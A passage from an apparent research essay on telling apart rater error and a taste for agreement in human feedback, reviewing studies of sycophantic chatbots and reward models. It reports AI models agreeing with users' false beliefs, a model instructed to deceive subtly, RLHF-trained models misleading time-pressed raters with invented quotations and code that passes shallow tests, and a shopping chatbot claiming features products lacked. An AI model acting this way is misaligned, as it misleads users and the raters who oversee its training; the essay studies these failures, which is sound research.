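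The remedy that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested also suits some diagnoses better than others. They trained the reward models further on 500 extra pairs in which the agreeable rewrite was always marked as the rejected response. The models then preferred the agreeable version 7.9 percentage points less often, although the margin of error included no change. They also disagreed with the human majority more often, with the rate rising from 40.6% to 44.4%, again within the margin of error. The researchers attribute this rise to overcorrection, because the models had already favoured agreement slightly less than people did before the extra training.

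### What a reward model can reveal about its raters

If flipping the user's view changes a reward model's scores for the same two responses, the stated view caused the change. This is stronger evidence about the reward model than a regression can provide. A taste for agreement among the raters who labelled the training data is one possible explanation for the change, but there are at least four others.

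The raters may have deferred to users whose claims they could not check. A reward model trained on their choices would learn the same thing as one trained on the choices of raters who knowingly preferred agreement.

The link may also come from users who were right. Wang and colleagues built such a link into their data to test a method for removing it. The user always suggests the correct answer, and the phrase "Yes, you are right" opens the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. No rater was involved, so neither a rater's taste nor a rater's error could explain the link. A reward model that used only the phrase would still predict 80% of the choices correctly, and would learn to add 1.39 to the log-odds of any response that contained it. It could then reward the same phrase when the user is wrong.

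The underlying language model can also matter. The three Skywork models in the test by Fein and colleagues went through the same training pipeline but started from different language models. They followed wrong suggestions in 23.7%, 30.8% and 43.1% of cases. Differences between the raters cannot explain this spread. Model size may explain some of it, since the smallest model had the highest rate and correct suggestions also disrupted its judgments more.

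Finally, some of the labels may come from language models rather than people. Developers increasingly combine the two, and the general-purpose models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured agreement far more than people did. A reward model trained partly on such labels could learn a preference that its human raters never had.

Even if a reward model passes the test, its raters may still have a taste for agreement. Developers may have filtered the data, or the training may have failed to pick up a weak preference in the raters' choices.

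Researchers can learn more about raters from reward models if they control who supplies the labels. They could have specialists and non-specialists judge the same pairs, then train two copies of the same starting model, one on each group's labels. If flipping the user's view changed only the scores from the model trained on non-specialists' labels, lack of knowledge would be a likely cause. Comparing the two groups' choices directly would be simpler, since the researchers would already have them. The main advantage of the reward models is that they could score many prompts that neither group had seen.

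### Running the flip on people

A more direct method is to flip the user's view in the prompts that human raters see. Each rater should see only one version of a given question, since anyone who saw both would notice what had changed. The order of the responses should be random. Raters should choose a response before estimating how likely each answer is to be true, so that the question about truth does not influence their choice.

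Such an experiment needs more ratings than the roughly 300 votes that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected on agreeable rewrites. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 56% at the usual significance level, researchers need about 1,100 ratings for each version of the prompt. Ratings of the same question tend to resemble each other, so the number needed is higher still.

Researchers could use Fein and colleagues' filter and include only questions that a rater had answered correctly some days earlier, without seeing any user's view. This would exclude raters who already held the misconception. But a rater who had guessed correctly would look like someone who knew the answer and then gave in to the user. Studies of people therefore need the condition in which the user suggests the correct answer just as much as studies of reward models do. Raters who abandon their earlier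 answer even when the user supports it did not know it very well.

Raters may still defer to the user despite the filter. Someone who was fairly sure last week that nails stop growing may become less sure after reading that the user thinks otherwise, especially if the user claims to be a nurse. The raters' estimates of truth can help detect this deference. If p is the same under every version of the prompt, the term 2β(p₊ − p₋) is zero and the effect of the flip is 2τ. If p changes with the user's view, at least part of the effect is deference, although a rater who likes agreement may also report that the agreeing answer is more likely to be true.

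The surest way to hold p constant is to make sure raters know the truth under every version of the prompt. The deferential rater would then choose the false response equally often whatever the user thought. The physiologist would still choose it more often when the user believed the claim (40%) than when the user rejected it (3%).

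## Showing raters the correct answer

The most direct test of rater error is to show the same pairs of responses to two randomly assigned groups and tell one group the correct answer. The drop in how often the informed group chooses the agreeing response, compared with the other group, measures error. The amount by which the informed group's remaining preference for agreement exceeds the preference in the no-view control measures taste.

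Searches of the preprint literature found no study that shows raters the correct answer when they compare agreeing and correcting responses. Sharma and colleagues had raters compare these responses without showing them the answer. Other researchers told people which statements were false, but then gave them a choice unrelated to agreement.

### Setting up the comparison

In the fingernail example, both groups read the user's message and the two responses. One group also reads a short note above the responses, explaining that hair and nails do not grow after death and citing its source, an anatomy textbook. The note must stay outside the responses because crossing out a false sentence in one would make that response uglier as well as showing the error. As in the prompt flip, each rater sees a question only once. A control group reads the same note and responses, but the user only asks whether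 nails grow after death.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) made a similar comparison for advertising in chatbot answers. Its raters judged the same pairs through the same interface, with and without an advertising label, so that any difference in their choices came from the label.

Suppose half the raters resemble the unsure rater and half resemble the physiologist. They choose the agreeing response 45% of the time without the note and 26% of the time with it, while the control group chooses that response 12% of the time. The 45% then consists of 19 points of error, 14 of taste and 12 of noise. Because the 26% is an average, researchers would need each rater to judge a few dozen different pairs to measure how taste varies between raters.

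For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 26% and 12%, researchers need about 120 ratings per group. If the residual preference is only 15%, they need about 2,000 per group to distinguish it from 12%.

The noise may be larger than 12%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, ten raters judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every preference was equally strong, raters picked their usual favourite 80% of the time and the other response 20%. Knowing the correct answer might make choices more consistent, but a residual preference of 20% would not be surprising even among raters who dislike flattery. Averages can still be reliable even when individual choices are inconsistent. When *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its data into random halves, the preferences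 estimated from the two halves matched almost perfectly.

### Misconceptions judged without the answer

Sharma and colleagues tested raters on the list of 266 misconceptions that includes the one about fingernails. About half came from an existing test of truthfulness and a podcast about health myths. GPT-4 proposed the rest, which one of the researchers checked. In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment.

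The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability that the language model Claude 2 gave each one of being true. The easiest level includes the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun looks yellow from space. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so roughly the first six levels fall within that narrow range. The fingernail claim is in the fifth level, although many people would find it believable.

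Five crowdworkers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. They saw the prompt, a response that agreed with its misconception, and a correction with an explanation, and said which response was better. They were not allowed to look anything up. Sharma and colleagues found that the crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

The same experiment also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. The model scored the agreeing response above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. The crowdworkers did not judge the bare corrections.

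Several features of the experiment suggest it mainly measured rater error. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no pride at stake, and they had no way to check a claim they were unsure about. The agreeing responses were also unusually persuasive. The researchers told a language model to deceive people subtly, then used a reward model to select the best of 4,096 attempts, but they describe no such selection for the corrections. The model's instructions asked for a paragraph that would convince a human of the misconception and mentioned no user whose feelings needed sparing, so raters were in effect comparing an argument for a false claim with an argument against it.

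A taste for agreement could still have contributed. The missing conditions would be easy to add, since each needs only another 1,330 comparisons on the same pairs. The responses might need little rewriting for the control, because they are arguments about a claim and don't have to refer to the user.

The difficulty levels would also help check whether raters accepted the answers. Raters who know that every claim is false should fall for hard misconceptions no more often than easy ones. If raters still chose the agreeing response more often as difficulty increased, some of them would probably not have believed the note.

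Another part of the experiment suggests how much correct judgments could improve an assistant. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to deceive, had it write 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used a reward model to pick the best. The answer chosen by the Claude 2 reward model supported the misconception about 75% of the time. With a hypothetical judge that always preferred a truthful answer if there was one, the figure was about 25%. Better judgments could therefore remove about two-thirds of these failures. In the remaining cases, the model had produced no truthful answer.

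### Marked falsehoods and admissions of ignorance

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) came closest to testing raters who know the truth. They recruited 300 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person took part in one of four experiments and made five choices, each between two ChatGPT answers.

In experiments A and B, both answers had the same text. One was plain, and the other showed true statements in bold and underlined, and false ones in grey and crossed out. In experiments C and D, the user asked about an event too recent for ChatGPT to know about. One answer admitted not knowing about it, the other confidently gave false information, and the instructions explained the difference.

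Experiments B and D added a truth check. After participants chose an answer, the other one disappeared, and they had to judge whether a particular sentence in their chosen answer was true. Those who got it wrong had to wait 30 seconds before trying again.

| Experiment | Choice | Truth check | Chose the plain or false version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain or marked text | No | 223 of 370 (60.1%) |
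| B | Plain or marked text | Yes | 192 of 375 (51%) |
| C | Confident falsehood or admitted ignorance | No | 247 of 355 (69.6%) |
| D | Confident falsehood or admitted ignorance | Yes | 273 of 400 (68.25%) |

The percentages come from the paper, although the counts for experiment A give 60.3%. The truth check reduced the preference for plain text by about nine points and hardly changed the preference for falsehoods. The nine-point difference is uncertain, with a margin of error of at least seven points, and the penalty makes it hard to interpret. Participants may have chosen the marked version to avoid the wait rather than because they had begun to care more about the truth.

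None of these experiments tests a taste for agreement, because no user states a belief for the answer to agree with. In A and B, both versions contain the same false statements, so choosing the plain one does not mean choosing falsehood over truth. By the time participants chose, they had already learned from the marks which statements were false, so the marks were of little further use and mostly added clutter. Participants said the marked version made facts easier to check but the plain one looked neater.

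Researchers could vary the amount of clutter to measure its effect. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) had participants rank several ways of marking how factual a response was, along with a version without marks. One way coloured the whole text, another highlighted only the doubtful parts, and a third added numerical scores.

Experiments C and D had participants choose between a falsehood and an honest answer, and most seem to have understood this. In D, 85% of those who had chosen the falsehood judged the test sentence correctly. But the honest answer gave them no information about the event. People may choose an invented answer because it attempts the question, and those who dislike "I don't know" may not dislike corrections, which do answer the question.

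Participants in experiment D also seemed to disapprove of their own choices. They gave an average score of 1.25 out of 5 to the statement that ChatGPT should provide information even if it is incorrect, yet they chose incorrect information 68% of the time. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who say they prefer healthy food and then buy junk food. Participants may also have thought they were judging which answer read better. The researchers repeated the experiments with ChatGPT playing people of the same age, sex and education. In experiment C, the simulated participants chose the admission of ignorance 70.8% of the time, compared with 30.4% for real participants, so using simulated raters would have reversed the result.

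The paper's breakdown of experiment C by gender gives 247 choices for admitted ignorance and 108 for the falsehood, the reverse of the text. The labels in the breakdown are probably swapped, because the abstract and a later comparison both support the text. In experiment D, participants with only a high-school education and those with postgraduate degrees mostly chose the honest answer, while those with bachelor's degrees mostly chose the falsehood. This pattern is odd, but the high-school group was only two people, who made ten choices between them.

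### Wrong answers under time pressure

Raters can miss mistakes even when no user's belief is involved. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues noted that Sharma and colleagues had shown raters responses written to deceive, and tested whether ordinary training would also produce misleading answers. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. Raters then judged whether the models' answers were correct. The 35 people judging the story questions had three minutes for each, and the ten students judging the programs had ten minutes for each.

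After RLHF, raters accepted a larger share of the models' wrong answers. On story questions, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models hardly became more accurate. Some had learned to support wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, or to write programs that passed the simple tests raters tried but failed more thorough ones.

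Later work casts doubt on the explanation. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the study's code had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the stories at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but not for being correct. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer learned to score well with the reward model at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the study with human raters, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

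The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It has less effect on the finding that people short of time accept many wrong answers, because the raters did accept them, regardless of how the models came to write them. A typical story was about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, so a rater would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish it in time.

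Wen and colleagues asked raters which answers were correct, not which they preferred, and paid them more for correct judgments. This suits a study of error, but it gives a taste for agreement little chance to affect the ratings. Showing raters the correct answer would have made the task trivial.

### Answers that raters ignore or disbelieve

The design assumes that raters read the correct answer and believe it. In experiment B by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, participants chose the marked version, which labelled every factual statement as true or false, 183 times. In 47 of these cases (26%), the participant then misjudged a sentence with the marks still on the screen. The error rate was only slightly higher, at 30%, among those who chose the plain version. Some participants may have disagreed with the marks, but many probably paid them little attention.

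*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked what annotators read and found that they often did not finish a response, especially one they later rejected. The paper suggests adding comprehension questions about the later parts of responses. Raters could easily miss a correct answer at the bottom of the screen, so it should be short and come before the responses.

If 26% of raters ignore the note and all of them resemble the unsure rater, the share of agreeing choices falls from 45% to about 21%, instead of to 12%. The smaller drop understates rater error by about a quarter, but it does not make raters falsely appear to have a taste for agreement, because the same raters would ignore the note in the control, and the share of all raters choosing the false response there would also be about 21%.

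Deferential raters are a bigger problem because they treat the user's word as evidence, so they become more doubtful only when the user states a view. If 26% of such raters ignore the note, they choose the agreeing response about 21% of the time when the user believes the claim and about 15% in the control. That gap is equivalent to a τ of about 0.4, or a quarter of the physiologist's taste for agreement, even though none of these raters has such a taste.

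A short quiz after the choice would show how many raters took in the answer. Reporting results for everyone and then adjusting the estimate of error is safer than excluding raters who fail the quiz. People who like agreement may be especially unwilling to accept a correction, so excluding them would understate the taste for agreement. For example, if 74% of raters took in the answer and agreeing choices fell by 24.5 points, the full effect of knowing the truth is about 24.5 ÷ 0.74, or 33 points. This adjustment assumes that the note did not affect the raters who failed the quiz.

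Some raters will keep a false belief even after reading a careful note that corrects it. The list of misconceptions by Sharma and colleagues includes the claims that climate change is a hoax and that vaccines are dangerous. These were among the easiest for Claude 2 to reject, but a person who believes them may distrust the researchers more than the chatbot. Claims that people will give up readily, such as the one about fingernails, are better suited to a study of the taste for agreement.

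### Raters who guess what the researchers want

A rater who reads that a claim is false and then chooses between a response that supports it and one that corrects it can easily guess which choice looks better. Raters who privately prefer agreement may choose the correction to avoid seeming foolish. The experiment would then find no taste for agreement, although the same people might reward agreement when they didn't think they were being tested. The control does not solve this, because it gives raters no preference for agreement to suppress.

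In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw the correct answer beside two anonymous responses, which is almost the design needed here. However, they had to judge mainly on correctness and could consider fluency or politeness only to break ties. These instructions are sensible for checking a model's accuracy, but a rater who follows them cannot express a taste for agreement.

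*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive, without suggesting that they ought to like more personalised answers. That wording would suit a study of taste better. Third-party raters need a slightly different question, because what they want may differ from what they think the user wants.

Researchers can also make the purpose less obvious by putting a factual note above every item, including many where the user is right and some where the note has no bearing on the choice. The correct answer then supports the agreeing response about as often as it contradicts it. To estimate how much raters' guesses about the purpose affect their choices, researchers can tell one group that most people choose the more accurate response and another that most people choose the more supportive one. If the two groups choose similarly, such guesses are unlikely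 to explain the study's main result. If their choices differ greatly, a low residual preference is weak evidence that raters have no taste for agreement.

### Correct answers that embarrass the asker

An asker who learns the correct answer also learns that they were wrong, which could itself affect which response they choose. Someone who feels foolish may find the agreeing response comforting, or may resent a chatbot that encouraged the mistake.

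Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, ran the closest experiment on askers. Carro wanted to find out whether people distrust an agreeable chatbot only because it misinforms them or also because it agrees. A hundred participants answered three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in, and could change their answers after consulting a chatbot. Half used the standard ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with everything they said. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Half of each group learned the correct answer after each question.

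In the standard group, 47 of 50 participants consulted the chatbot and followed its advice on all three questions. In the agreeable group, 29 of 50 did. Of these 29, 16 never learned the correct answers and 13 did. If half the group learned the answers, the chatbot was followed by 64% of those who didn't learn them and 52% of those who did, a difference that chance could easily produce. Self-reported trust in the agreeable chatbot fell significantly only among participants who learned the answers. But 15 of the 16 who kept following it without learning the answers called it unreliable or inaccurate. One participant in the agreeable group who had not learned the answers commented that "it was nice to make me believe in my answer".

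These results suggest that askers can dislike obvious agreement even before they learn that it misled them. They do not measure a taste for agreement, because participants never chose between an agreeing and a correcting response. A person could enjoy hearing that they were right about Napoleon and still decide not to rely on the chatbot for the next question. The standard chatbot was presumably also more accurate. Carro acknowledges that the agreeable version was so exaggerated that participants may have reacted to its tone.

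Other studies find that askers like agreement, but these studies have no answer key. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. People may like agreement because it makes them feel understood, but some of these people may also have believed the chatbot was right to support them.

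An asker may also be persuaded by an objection and still dislike the assistant that raised it. In Naveed and Fain's study, people who discussed their opinions with the objective assistant were more likely to lose confidence in those opinions than people who used the ordinary version, but they also rated the objective assistant as less trustworthy. These are group averages, so the people who lost confidence may not be the ones who gave the low ratings.

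Giving askers the answer just before they choose may also make them stop caring which response is accurate, because the correction then tells them nothing new. The control accounts for this, as it does for any other change in β. It may help to wait a few days between revealing the answer and asking for a choice, so that the embarrassment has time to fade.

### Errors in the answer key

A wrong answer key reverses the comparison, because the agreeing response is then correct. Sharma and colleagues warn that some of the misconceptions they use may be true. One of the harder ones is that an exponential always grows faster than a polynomial function. Any growing exponential eventually overtakes every polynomial, so a rater who sides with the user has a reasonable case, although a mathematician would object to "always".

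If the key is wrong for 5% of items, and raters recognise this and choose the true response 88% of the time, these items add almost four points to the share of agreeing choices. The control, in which the user states no view, removes this false sign of a taste for agreement, because well-informed raters will choose the same response there. Raters who know less are a harder problem, because they may believe the wrong key and choose the false response, which the researchers will record as a success.

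Researchers can reduce such errors by building the key more carefully. For Sharma and colleagues, one researcher used a search engine and GPT-4 to check the misconceptions that GPT-4 had proposed. Wen and colleagues got the answers to their story questions from three to five readers who had no time limit, and their programs had to pass an average of 34 tests each. The raters' choices can also reveal mistakes in the key. If many raters reject the supplied answer even when the user states no view, researchers should recheck that item before counting anyone's choice as a taste for agreement.

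## Warnings, rewards for accuracy and later outcomes where no answer key exists

Many questions people ask chatbots have no answer key. Suppose a user left a friend out of a weekend trip and asks whether that was wrong. The agreeing response calls it a reasonable decision, and the correcting response says the friend has good reason to feel hurt. Sensible people might side with either, so researchers cannot print the correct answer above the responses.

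When no answer key exists, researchers can use three substitutes. Warning raters that a chatbot tends to side with its users should lower p, their estimate of the probability that the agreeing response is right, if they had been treating the chatbot's support as evidence. Paying for accuracy should raise β, the weight they give to being right. Asking for a second rating once the consequences are known lets raters correct p, if those consequences are informative. A taste for agreement should persist after a warning but count for less when raters are paid for accuracy. None of these methods establishes that the agreeing response was wrong, so they all provide weaker evidence than an answer key.

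### A banner above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 people who were discussing their own disputes with a chatbot. Participants had to recognise an experience of their own in one of four scenarios, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. They then discussed that experience for eight turns. They all used the same version of GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and to be polite and empathic.

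The groups differed only in the banner above the chat. One group saw no banner, and another saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The last saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The table compares the two warnings with the no-banner condition. The numbers are Cohen's d, the difference between group averages in standard deviations.

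| Measure | Warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Perceived quality of its responses | no reliable change | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
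| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Even the significant effects are small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.11 means there is about a 53% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would rate the chatbot lower than one who did not.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influences them. The first claim is better supported than the second. The estimated effect on participants' belief that they were in the right is only slightly smaller than the effect on perceived objectivity. The researchers also decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For the belief about being right, the margins of error extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so neither warning counts as ineffective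 on that measure. For willingness to repair the conflict, only the stronger warning does. The paper does cite a similar result from political discussions, where Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots can cause.

### Does the liking survive knowledge?

Participants who read the warning trusted the chatbot a little less, so at least some of them had taken it in. But they felt about as understood, validated and cared for as participants who did not read it. This second result is the best evidence here of a taste for agreement, because if those feelings had depended on believing the chatbot was an honest judge, they should have weakened along with the trust.

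However, the warning described how the chatbot tends to respond, and nobody told the participants that they had been wrong. Someone can accept that a chatbot flatters people who behave badly and still think they behaved well. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a related tendency, the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

A rater with no taste for agreement might also respond only slightly to such a vague warning. Suppose the user who left out a friend is 80% sure of having been right. Support from a candid chatbot that judges such disputes correctly 80% of the time should raise that confidence to 94%, while support from one that always agrees should leave it at 80%. Most people have heard that chatbots flatter, so the user might already give the always-agreeing kind a one-in-four chance. Support should then raise the user's confidence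 to 89%. If the warning increases that chance to one in two, it lowers this confidence only from 89% to 86%, even though the user cares only about the truth.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops this point in a formal model of longer conversations. Its simulated users reason perfectly, suspect that the chatbot may be sycophantic, and try to work out how sycophantic it is. They still spiral into false beliefs, though much less often than users who suspect nothing. They soon grow sceptical of an extremely sycophantic chatbot because it is easier to detect. A rater who is still influenced after a warning can therefore be making an error, even if they reason perfectly.

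The experiment also had no candid chatbot for comparison. Participants did not choose between an agreeing and a correcting response, so the study does not estimate how strongly they preferred agreement, either with or without the warning. They may have felt understood because of the chatbot's empathic tone, which belongs in the style term s. A candid chatbot with the same tone might have made them feel just as understood.

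*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes the missing comparison but no warning. Its sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots had identical instructions on tone and differed only in how they treated the user's views. Of the participants, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. Researchers could add a warning for half the participants and see whether that share falls.

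The warning should appear above the candid chatbots too. If ratings of all versions fall equally, the warning has caused general distrust rather than helping people recognise undeserved agreement. This comparison needs a large sample. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect a difference of 0.15 between two groups. To detect a difference of 0.15 in the warning's effect between two chatbots, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each of four groups.

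A simpler improvement is to ask for a second rating after the debriefing. Ibrahim and colleagues ended the experiment by telling participants that the researchers had assigned the chatbot its supportive stance, and that this stance was not a real judgement of their behaviour. Participants learn much more from this than from a banner. In the example above, a user who believes the debriefing should return to 80% confidence. If participants still rated the chatbot as highly after the debriefing, they could not be relying on its verdict as evidence, although its arguments might still have persuaded them.

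### People who noticed by themselves

Some users notice a chatbot's sycophancy without being warned about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses online discussions among people who had noticed it in ChatGPT. About 9% of the discussions included serious concerns, for example that constant validation reinforces bad decisions. Other users still valued the validation as emotional support, and some compared it with established methods in psychotherapy.

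The second group looks like people with a taste for agreement, but they may think their feelings deserved validation, in which case the agreement was warranted. Some users also lost motivation and doubted their own work once they realised their confidence rested on flattery. They had enjoyed the praise because they believed it. We cannot tell from these posts how common either reaction is, because people who post about sycophancy have unusually strong feelings about it.

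### Insincere flattery from a shop

Research on advertising offers better evidence that people can like praise they recognise as insincere. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta ran three experiments on blatant flattery, which their university summarises in a press article (HKUST, 2010). In one, participants read a leaflet from a department store that complimented them on their fashion sense. Some then had five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others could take as long as they liked. The hurried participants gave much more favourable answers. Chan and Sengupta infer that people automatically like the flatterer and then correct for the obvious sales motive, but keep their first reaction.

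In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a store that had not flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later. This 26-point difference may be imprecise. HKUST mentions a sample of 55 students for one of the studies, and if the coupon experiment had about that many participants, the margin of error would be about 24 points.

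These results raise a concern about chatbot ratings, since a user who clicks a thumbs-up a few seconds after reading an answer is more like the hurried participants than the careful ones. Waiting a few days before asking for a rating might not help, because the user may still like the answer after forgetting the reason to discount that feeling.

But an insincere compliment can still be true. The store could not have seen the participants' clothes, but some participants may dress well, and they could dismiss the leaflet as evidence and still agree with it. The three-day result may also involve error, if participants had forgotten by then why they distrusted the store.

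The third experiment is more useful for telling error from taste. Participants who wrote about one of their own good qualities before reading the leaflet were not affected by the flattery. This suggests that flattery works by satisfying a wish to feel good about oneself, which can also be satisfied in other ways. Researchers could give the same exercise to people about to rate chatbots. If it reduced their preference for the agreeing response without changing their estimate of how likely that response was to be right, the preference would probably come from a taste for agreement. Researchers would have to measure both the preference and the estimate, because people who feel secure may also find it easier to admit a mistake.

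### Paying raters to be accurate

Survey researchers have faced a similar problem with political facts. Democrats and Republicans give different answers to questions such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. They may hold different beliefs, or they may know the answer and prefer one that favours their own side. In 2015, Bullock and colleagues and, separately, Prior, Sood and Khanna offered respondents money for correct answers. In both studies, the payments narrowed the gap between the parties' answers. One interpretation is that part of the original gap did not reflect sincere beliefs.

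The same reasoning applies to raters. As described earlier, if payment doubles β to 4, the physiologist's agreeing choices should drop to 12% and the unsure rater's should hardly change, so a large fall would indicate a taste for agreement.

The rival interpretation is that payment also increases effort. Raters who expect a bonus may read more carefully, search their memory or consider the other side of the argument. Suppose this extra thought lowers the unsure rater's p from 0.45 to 0.25. With β at 4, the log-odds are 4 × (−0.5) = −2, so this rater drops to 12%, the same as the physiologist, although here the payment has removed an error rather than outweighed a taste for agreement.

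Researchers can look for signs of effort, such as longer reading times. They can also wait to offer one group payment for accuracy until its members have read the responses and put them away, which limits how much extra effort can help. Penalties can also have side effects, as with the 30-second wait that Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues imposed on people who misjudged a sentence.

It may be better to pay raters for accurate estimates of p and leave their choice between responses unpaid. Raters would estimate how likely each response is to be right, with a bonus for good estimates, and then pick the response they would rather receive. The bonus discourages them from calling a response accurate merely because they like it, while the unpaid choice lets them act on any taste for agreement. If raters paid for accuracy give the agreeing response a 10% chance of being right and still choose it almost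 half the time, careless or insincere estimates are a less likely explanation.

All of this needs something to score the estimates against, which personal questions lack. Researchers could ask a panel of strangers to read both friends' accounts of the weekend trip, then reward raters for predicting the panel's verdict. Tests of language models already use such verdicts. Naveed and Fain, for example, included Reddit posts about quarrels in which the site's judgement had gone against the person telling the story. But a user can correctly predict that the panel will side with the friend and still think the panel is mistaken, so researchers can't infer from the prediction who the user thinks was right.

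Another option is to let people use the advice in decisions that have consequences for them. Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that extra sycophancy made a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, had 1,500 participants make incentivised choices in tasks such as allocating investments, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning before they consulted the chatbot. The ordinary version was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported that leaning, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely.

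After each decision, the researchers also measured participants' willingness to use the same chatbot again, in a way that gave them a reason to answer honestly. Demand for the more sycophantic version was lower, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the drop in usefulness and enjoyment. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already provide about as much validation as people want, rather than concluding that people dislike sycophancy. The incentives may have reduced the appeal of agreement, but the study had no group without incentives for comparison. Running the same tasks with and without incentives would test this.

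### Bias for and against the reader

The news experiment by Chopra and colleagues separates a wish for accuracy from a wish for confirmation without knowing which articles are true, because it varies only what people believe about the source. The participants were more than 7,000 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020. Some came to believe that the outlet was unbiased, which provides a comparison for both kinds of bias. Voters turned away from an outlet they thought was biased against their side but not from one they thought was biased towards it.

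Both directions of bias are needed to separate readers' desire for accuracy from their taste for agreement. Let a be the demand that an outlet loses because bias makes it less accurate. Let c be the demand that it gains by taking the reader's side, or loses by taking the other side. A hostile bias then lowers demand by a + c, and a friendly bias lowers it by a − c. If demand hardly changes when the bias is friendly, a and c must be about equal. Chopra and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model, and an earlier version of the paper reports that the two motives were similarly important.

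An experiment that tested only the friendly bias would have shown almost no effect, and researchers might have concluded that readers did not care about accuracy. The warning study has this limitation, because its banners described only a bias towards the user. Researchers could describe one chatbot as inclined to side with users, another as inclined to contradict them and a third as even-handed, then let people choose one to discuss their dispute with. People who care only about accuracy should avoid the first two equally. Anyone who avoids only the chatbot that contradicts users is trading accuracy for agreement.

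This conclusion assumes that people think both biases reduce accuracy equally. A Trump voter may believe that a right-wing slant leaves out less of what matters, and a user who is confident they were right may expect a supportive chatbot to be right more often. Their choices would then reflect beliefs about accuracy as well as a taste for agreement. Researchers who borrow the design should therefore ask participants how accurate they expect each source to be.

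### Rating again once the consequences are known

Some advice can be judged by its results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used such judgements to improve the training of chatbots that advise shoppers. A language model played the customers and judged the service. One version of the chatbot learned from judgements made straight after the conversation, as in ordinary RLHF. The other learned from hindsight feedback, given after the simulated customers found out how the purchase had turned out.

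The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people recruited online. Each participant shopped for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn about its features only by asking the chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

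| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants first rated the two chatbots almost identically, although one gave much worse advice. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Once participants discovered this, its rating fell by more than a point. The other chatbot's rating did not change, so rating the chatbots twice does not explain the fall.

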